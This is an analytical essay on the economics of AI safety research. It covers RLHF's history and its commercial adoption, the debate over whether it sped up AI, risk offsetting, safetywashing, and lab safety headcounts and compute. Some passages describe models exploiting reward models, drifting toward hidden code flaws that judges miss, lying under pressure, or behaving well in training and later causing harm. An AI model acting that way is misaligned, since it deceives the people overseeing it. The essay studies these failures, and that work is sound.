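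### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. A video game comes with a score, but many tasks don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. If a programmer writes a rough rule, the robot may score well without doing what the programmer wanted. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, connected this problem to recent worries that AI systems' objectives would diverge from human values. They thought that a way to communicate people's real goals to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing them.

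Their method learns the reward function from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model scores every moment of each clip, and the scores add up to totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

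This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 2 to a clip of a robot falling over and 1 to a clip of it landing on its feet. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the fall. If the person picks the landing, training adjusts the reward model so that landings score higher relative to falls. Meanwhile, the robot practises by trial and error to earn a high score from the reward model, and people compare new clips of its latest attempts.

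The reward model saves labour. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to score all of it would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage.

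"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also showed how a learned reward can go wrong. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and present their own contribution as making the approach work at a much larger scale. OpenAI was then a non-profit and did not set up a profit-making arm until 2019, so its donors and DeepMind's owner, Google, paid for this stage years before either lab sold a product that used the method.

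### From simulated robots to customers' requests

Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he wanted to move on to language models almost immediately, but the work took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. His team at OpenAI finished its first language-model project in 2019, then refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team later applied it to the models OpenAI sold.

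The main model was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, or weights. It had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a customer asks. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and this project, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line from a web page.

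*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

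The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had no part in the training preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of those who did.

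The final stage of training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for customers' tasks. A manager could accept that argument on commercial grounds, without any interest in safety.

The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but it was no better without that instruction and much worse when told to be toxic. It didn't improve on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. Customers were paying for a model that did as they asked, but such a model is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.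 InstructGPT was therefore mostly product safety work, regardless of what had motivated the research behind it.

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for business customers, and that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, having trained it with the same methods apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

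### What labs use now

Other labs adopted RLHF quickly. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) described it as a key component of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

Researchers have since found simpler ways to use the same kind of data. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists three of them. Direct Preference Optimization builds the Bradley–Terry formula into the language model's training, which removes the need for a separate reward model. Identity Policy Optimization also trains directly on pairs of answers, but doesn't assume that a reward model underlies people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label for whether each answer is desirable, rather than pairs of answers.

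Labs have also replaced some of the human judges. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a list of written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Labs now do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, so no one's preferences are needed.

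RLHF has become one of several training methods, though Trout judged in December 2025 that it and its descendants remained central to frontier systems. Labs don't publish full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from each method.

### Why it paid

OpenAI published the method, which made it a public good, but kept control of the models. A customer who wanted a system that followed instructions had to pay to use one. Once the method was part of a product, its benefit became excludable, because OpenAI could shut out anyone who didn't pay.

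The research was a worthwhile investment even though rivals could copy the method. Suppose, for illustration, that RLHF cost $20 million to develop and would add $200 million to a lab's profits if no other lab had it, but only $50 million once every rival had copied it. Even then, the lab would come out $30 million ahead. Unlike the $3 billion monitoring method in the discussion of liability, RLHF cost less than a single lab stood to gain from it.

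OpenAI also had assets that a rival couldn't get from the paper, including its customers' prompts and its contractors' rankings. This advantage was probably modest, because a competitor could hire its own 40 contractors. RLHF's low cost, which made it attractive to OpenAI, also made it cheap for others to imitate.

RLHF also did little damage to the product. Training on customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. They wanted a low alignment tax because labs might not adopt a technique that made their models less capable.

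That makes RLHF a poor sample from which to judge how the market treats safety research. It is famous because labs adopted it, and they did so because it was cheap and customers liked the result. A method that protected outsiders and made the model slightly worse for customers could have been just as valuable to society, but it wouldn't have spread this way. Commercial demand also came only after donors and Google had paid for the first experiments.

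### Did the early work make a catastrophe less likely?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which raises the question of whether it reduces risk overall. Researchers have argued for years about whether RLHF does. Christiano still stands behind his work on it. He thinks it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems before the basic solutions are in use, because until then nobody can observe how those solutions fail. More ambitious proposals also use the same ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge and learn from the judge's expensive verdicts.

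His defence assumes that labs would have adopted RLHF or some cruder substitute anyway, once it mattered commercially. On this view, the early work made RLHF available sooner and gave safety researchers a head start, while adding little to AI progress. His "wild" guess is that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

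Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. He thought the race would have started later without RLHF. As evidence, he noted that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined.

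The debate therefore depends heavily on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had sold a model trained to imitate highly rated answers and later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational design, to how easily anyone could try it, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter had found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the training data and other things at the same time.

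Habryka found further support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He took it as an example of what a lab gets without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, since earlier models without RLHF hadn't repeated themselves as Bing's did.

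Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and thought such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general intelligence. None of these numbers comes from a model that others could check. Habryka also worried about the number of companies joining the race, which a delay measured in weeks doesn't capture.

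Another critic argued that if labs would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if labs wouldn't have, the researchers did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. This is right, but if developing RLHF early helped safety researchers, it also helped the companies that wanted to sell chatbots.

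The objection Christiano found most compelling is that researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later ones. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. This weakens the main benefit he claims, which is the head start, while the size of the harm depends on how much of ChatGPT's success one attributes to RLHF. The early work could have raised or lowered catastrophic risk, and the people best placed to know disagree about which it did.

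### Work that people can't judge

RLHF rewards a model for what people approve of, so it works well when people can recognise a bad answer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and learned to respond to every prompt with a wedding party, the most positive subject it had found. Anybody could see this failure, and no lab could sell such a model, so labs have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

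Suppose instead that a model writes two versions of a program, a sound one and a neater-looking one with a hidden security flaw. People who notice the flaw choose the sound version, and the rest choose the neater one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sound version's fitted score exceeds the other's by $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the share of people who choose the sound version. If 90% notice the flaw, the sound version scores 2.2 points higher. If only 20% notice, it scores 1.4 points lower, and training pushes the model towards hidden flaws. Hiring more people of the same skill would measure this mistaken preference more precisely without correcting it.

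Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on improving current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Christiano expects simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties, and perhaps to fail completely, because people will find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions. A system might also behave well throughout training and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Critics add that RLHF could make such problems harder to notice by removing their visible symptoms. Christiano replies that researchers can still study these failures by training models without RLHF or with deliberately weak judges.

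Customers will pay for some of the research this calls for, such as better ways to check code, because flawed code eventually causes breaches that they notice. But if a model behaves well until it can do catastrophic damage, its customers will have nothing to complain about beforehand.

OpenAI kept refining RLHF, but in 2024 it disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Leike had helped to lead. Trout describes the team as the company's only one dedicated to the safety and controllability of future superhuman systems, and treats its closure as evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks. One team's closure is weak evidence by itself, since a company can move research elsewhere. But we would expect such a closure if a lab's interest in supervising AI depended on whether customers could notice the improvement.

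## Can more safety research leave the risk as high as before?

The case for funding more catastrophic-risk safety research assumes that the research makes a catastrophe less likely. It might not, even if the researchers achieve their goals. Labs could respond to safer systems by deploying more of them. The research could mainly make AI more capable, as critics say of early work on RLHF. Or it could improve a lab's reputation without changing what the lab does.

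### Safer systems, and more of them

For small risks, the total is roughly the hazard of each unit of deployment multiplied by the number of units:

$$\text{total risk} = h \times D.$$

A unit of deployment might be a thousand AI agents running for a year. If research halves the risk per unit, $h$, and labs then double the number of units deployed, $D$, the total risk is unchanged. Only deployment that the research causes counts as an offset, since AI use would have grown anyway.

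A lab's response depends on how much the hazard was holding it back. Suppose the first unit earns a lab $10, and each further unit earns steadily less. The lab deploys until the next unit's profit equals $\ell$, its own expected loss from that unit, including any penalties. Deployment is then proportional to $10 - \ell$. Because $\ell$ rises and falls with the hazard, total risk is proportional to $\ell(10 - \ell)$. Halving the hazard has these effects:

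| Lab's own expected loss per unit | Change in deployment | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1, falling to $0.50 | Up 6% | Down 47% |
| $5, falling to $2.50 | Up 50% | Down 25% |
| $6.67, falling to $3.33 | Doubles | None |
| $8, falling to $4 | Triples | Up 50% |

A lab that bears 1% of the damage from a catastrophe is probably close to the top row. It was already mostly ignoring the hazard, so a lower hazard gives it little new reason to deploy. The externality that makes labs spend too little on safety therefore also limits how much they offset safety gains by deploying more.

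The offset is larger when worried staff, regulators or the public are holding a lab back and safety work removes their objection. For example, better misuse classifiers would end Anthropic's pause on general releases and directly increase deployment. Whether total risk fell would depend on how much danger the classifiers removed from each model.

Extra deployment can also raise risk more than proportionally. In Pinter's model, agents divert computing power, and when added AI capacity raises the risk, they divert even more. If each extra unit of diversion induces another 0.2 units in this way, the final increase is 1.25 times the initial one.

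### The dispute over car safety

The best-known argument about offsetting behaviour concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features compulsory, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that drivers took more risks because these rules made accidents less harmful to them. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

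Peltzman thought car occupants were safer but more people outside cars were dying. Robertson (1977) objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that several researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, whereas Peltzman had relied on trends in published fatality data.

In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) later examined 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After controlling for vehicle type and age, he found that the federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas a full offset would require more. Robertson estimated a total of about 37,000 fewer deaths.

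This is good evidence against the claim that reckless driving cancelled the whole benefit. It is weaker evidence on whether safer cars led people to drive further, since a death rate per mile doesn't account for the extra miles. AI labs also differ from drivers, who risk being hurt in their own crashes and don't gain customers by driving faster than others.

### Offsetting in a technology race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing for a strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may advance one level each period. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.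 A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by $e$, which is less than 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a state at level 2 leads a state at level 1, and $e$ is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% per attempt, both states wait. If the state at level 1 catches up, both deploy the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk. But if the risk of the most powerful version is below about 17%, both deploy it immediately.

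In the model with the paper's values, the overall chance of disaster is about 4% when the most powerful version carries a 25% risk. If safety research cuts that 25% to 15%, the overall chance rises to 16%. Even a cut to 6% would leave the overall chance above 6%, because the states would no longer have a reason to wait.

Military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear horrific mistakes. Stafford and colleagues warn that partial progress on safety could persuade governments to field such weapons while substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing results until they can greatly reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states will choose it instead.

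The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits this result to races in which competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Once they are, making those technologies safer reduces the total risk. Greater enmity makes a race more dangerous, but it also makes competitors more likely to be deploying the riskiest technologies already, so safety research is more likely to help.

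Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two other researchers built a related model of companies that trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company make its current system safer or build a more powerful one at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can push companies to use the whole benefit to improve performance. A company already at the limit of performance can't do this, so its system becomes safer.

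Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under restrictive assumptions. The reversal in the two-state example also depends partly on how few options the states have, since a small change in risk can move them from waiting to full deployment. A partial offset is much more plausible than a complete one, but neither paper estimates how large the offset is for real AI labs.

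### Safety work that mainly raises capability

An AI system can look safer simply because it makes fewer mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of more accurate classification, which could also perfect automated surveillance. Research that improves accuracy may therefore count as safety work without making society safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often safety benchmarks measure general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about 71%. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation measures how closely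 two rankings agree, from 100% if they are identical to −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark was meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for supervising systems more able than their supervisors | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
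| Fairness between groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resistance to tricks for getting round a model's rules | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. A lab could improve its scores on those tests just by training a larger model, which would probably also know more about weapons.

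How closely a property correlates with accuracy can depend on how it is measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards correct answers. Calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

These results show what the benchmarks measure when people compare different models, but not whether a particular research project raised capability. Someone who makes one model more truthful without making it larger may have achieved a real safety gain, even if larger models also tend to be more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but say that researchers often abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. They also argue that researchers should favour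 problems that won't disappear as models improve.

Later studies mostly support separating the two kinds of work. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from honesty, meaning whether a model lies under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Customers who pay for more accurate models may therefore not get more honest ones.

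*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 across 21 models. This is weak evidence, because half of the models refused every harmful request, so the test couldn't rank them against each other. But equally capable models from different organisations had different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerabilities much more than general improvements in capability would predict.

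But a low correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models similarly, while those meant to test the same safety property often didn't. According to the study, this doesn't prove poor design, because a safety property may have several parts. Still, a funder can't assume that a model that scores higher on one safety test will score higher on another.

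Some overlap between safety and capability research may be unavoidable. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the view that problems such as deception appear only in frontier models, so researchers need those models to study them, and the opposite view that researchers can make significant progress with weaker models. Those who hold the first view have to weigh the added risk of advancing the frontier against the value of what they learn.

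### Research that gives a lab credibility

A lab can publish sound safety research and ignore it when deciding what to release. The research may still help the lab recruit people who care about safety, or persuade legislators that it doesn't need regulation. If a project cuts risk by 5% but helps defeat a law that would have cut it by 20%, the public would have been better off with the law and no project.

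Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to public relations, especially when a company faces public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. They also blame researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

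This example of misleading claims doesn't show that research by labs usually delays regulation. Research can also give outsiders evidence against the lab that paid for it, and safety staff can warn the public about what they see. A useful test of whether research does more than improve a lab's image is whether its findings could change a costly decision. OpenAI's tests of Astra in August 2026 met this standard, since they helped trigger a pause in training.

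### When the research is still worth paying for

If greater deployment offsets only part of the benefit of safety research, the research still reduces risk, and the amount worth spending on it can even rise. Suppose that in the earlier worked example, labs deploy 41% more each time research halves the hazard, so total risk falls by 29% instead of 50%. Research is then half as effective, which doubles $k$ to $10 billion. Society's best budget rises from $26.5 billion to about $46 billion because there is more work left to do, while the lab's falls from $3.5 billion to zero. The research would stop being worth society's money as a way to reduce risk only if the offset were almost complete.

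Even if the risk stayed as high as before, people would get more use out of AI. But labs can charge for that use, so the benefit would go largely to labs and their customers. This weakens the case for asking taxpayers or donors to pay for the research.

Regulation can limit the offset, and safety research can make such regulation practical. A legislature is unlikely to require a monitor that doesn't exist or that makes a model nearly useless. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls the loss of usefulness one important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one. Research that reduces this loss could therefore lower risk even if no lab would adopt the result voluntarily.

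A safety standard for each AI model doesn't stop total risk from rising if labs deploy many more models, so a regulator may have to tighten the standard as use grows. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it. Weak regulation can backfire in this model, but suitable standards for both companies commit them to safer choices and can improve safety and performance.

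### Which research the objection touches most

Research on making models reliable and better at following instructions is the most likely to leave the risk as high as before, because customers want these improvements, which often make the model more capable and encourage wider use. Some work on scalable oversight has the same problem when researchers judge its success by how many difficult questions a model answers correctly. Small safety improvements to a system that a lab or government is holding back are also risky, because they may be just enough to get it deployed.

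Monitors for sabotage, methods for removing weapons knowledge and tests for dangerous capabilities give most customers little reason to buy more, so they are less likely to leave the risk as high as before. But they still can. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the same capability can help with chemistry tutoring and with causing harm, so removing it may drive away a lab's customers. A reassuring test result can also speed up a release. Funders can reduce this danger by supporting tests whose results outsiders can check, and by asking before the test which result would stop the release.

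## How much do frontier labs spend, and how many people do the work?

No audited figure is known for what any frontier lab spends on catastrophic-risk safety research. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed its S-1, the disclosure document that US regulators require before a listing (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). But going public doesn't oblige a lab to produce such a figure, because US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, not how much of it goes to safety.

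Outsiders have estimated labs' safety efforts by counting staff, and labs have occasionally announced what share of their computing power goes to safety. These measures use different definitions of safety, and the broader ones include a lot of product safety work.

### Counting staff from outside

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the labs how many of their people worked on safety, and they declined to tell her. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them. Glass.ai found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The four labs together employed more than 11,000 people, so about 3.4% of their staff worked on safety. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

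Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who appeared to work full time on safety. According to the column, which Mint also ran, that work included aligning models with human values, securing them, and keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The firm gave the labs the benefit of the doubt by counting people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

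The count of 373 could be too high or too low as a measure of how many people work on catastrophic risk. It includes people who protect users' mental health, which is valuable work but mostly serves customers. It also relies on a crawler, which will miss researchers whose online profiles don't mention safety. Olson acknowledged that the method gives only a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. xAI didn't reply. The labs know whom they employ, so their refusal makes the complaint hard to accept in full. But Anthropic made the substantive point that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, not just one department. A count of full-time specialists would miss 300 engineers who each spent a third of their time on safety, even though together they would do the work of 100 full-time people.

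Counting in full-time equivalents (FTEs) is meant to account for part-time work. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among several part-time people. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that the whole field, including universities, non-profits and government bodies, had about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

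McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and then making what he called an intuitive guess. For the big labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and output, and counted only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. His estimate for the UK's AI Security Institute was 50, more than for any lab.

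Readers of the post were surprised by how low the lab figures were. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating labs that had grown quickly. He also acknowledged that many staff might work on safety only part of the time. His lab figures therefore have the same gap as Glass.ai's, despite the unit.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were higher than his old ones, apparently because the earlier counts had missed people. Extrapolating from those revisions, the commenter suggested that the true 2025 figure was 50–100% higher than McAleese's count, which would put the technical field at 900–1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and changed his model of how they grow.

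The changed model makes McAleese's growth rate unreliable because it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. McAleese conceded that his figure for 2015 was too high for this reason. The inflated early numbers lower his fitted growth rate for technical FTEs, which is 21% a year. His separate estimates of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply 26% a year, though part of that increase comes from a longer list of organisations.

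McAleese's count of 40 people at Anthropic is compatible with Glass.ai's count of 119, which came later and covered much more than research. The number of people at Anthropic working full time on research that could prevent a catastrophe was probably nearer 40 than 119 in 2025. Even 119 may be too low a count of everyone there who tries to stop its models from doing harm of any kind.

Any count from before November 2026 is also out of date. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur. Most came from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also reports more than 100 additional technical employees. If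 Glass.ai counted everyone in this second group, that group alone would raise its March figure for Anthropic by over 80%.

Not all of the transferred staff should count toward the catastrophic-risk total. Anthropic had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and any software company would pay for some of that work. Still, the transfers took people away from building stronger models, so they reduced the company's capability research more than hiring 100 outsiders would have.

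### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power (compute) for safety work during the week of 13–20 July, according to a breakdown it published on 17 September 2026. This work included areas such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The research and development total excludes the compute that runs Claude for customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute could be much smaller.

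Anthropic called the estimate conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted compute as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally. The rule is sensible for a company measuring itself, because the opposite rule would let it describe half its research as safety.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. AI agents now carry out part of Anthropic's research, and Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all report that 12% of the agents' research compute went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combined the two figures and reported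 that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is a different activity from safety research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of its agents and allocation of compute as separate measurements.

On the majority reading, the two figures together say something about the remaining research. Let $f$ be the fraction of research compute that AI-led work uses, and $r$ the safety share of the rest. Then

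$$0.12f + r(1-f) = 0.06.$$

If agents used a quarter of the research compute that week, safety work got 4% of the remaining compute. If they used half, safety work got none of the remainder, so they can't have used more than half. Agents therefore spent a larger share of their compute on safety than everyone else did. One possible reason is that evaluating and studying existing models is easier to hand over to an agent than a large training run.

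A single week is a small sample. Safety's share of compute would fall during a large training run and rise between runs, even if the safety teams' work didn't change. Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. That should make safety's share of research staff larger than its share of research compute. Glass.ai's 3.4% doesn't refute this, because it is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, rather than of research staff.

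### OpenAI's percentages

OpenAI has announced larger numbers, but they measure other things. When it launched its superalignment team in 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, it promised the work 20% of its computing power, according to Mint. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, to be used over four years, so the amount would not grow with the company.

The difference matters because labs grow fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year. If its compute has grown at the same rate, 20% of what it had in 2023 would be less than 1% of what it had three years later. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. How much of the promised compute the team received isn't public, and the pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

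Mark Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's research, has since told MIT Technology Review that the company was shifting 5–10% of its compute to safety. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% unless both are shares of the same total. For a lab that uses half its compute for research, 5–10% of all compute would be 10–20% of research compute.

OpenAI's other 20% figure refers to the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026. As Constantin reported, the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, which is only the riskiest. If that work were a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total. Monitoring may lower the risk more directly than any research project does, but it applies a method OpenAI already has, so it gives rivals nothing to copy, except perhaps what OpenAI learns about making monitors cheaper.

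### A low and a high estimate in dollars

Anthropic is the only lab for which the published numbers allow even a rough dollar estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, the company spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The figures don't separate research from serving customers, so the calculation below assumes half went to each. It also assumes that the one week in July was typical and that an employee costs $1 million a year.

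| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety research | 6%, of which half concerns catastrophic risk: $0.6 billion | 10%, including work that also raises capability: $2.0 billion |
| Filters that catch misuse | Not counted | 4% of all compute: $1.6 billion |
| Staff | 40 people: $0.04 billion | 400 people: $0.4 billion |
| **Total per year** | **About $0.6 billion** | **$4.0 billion** |

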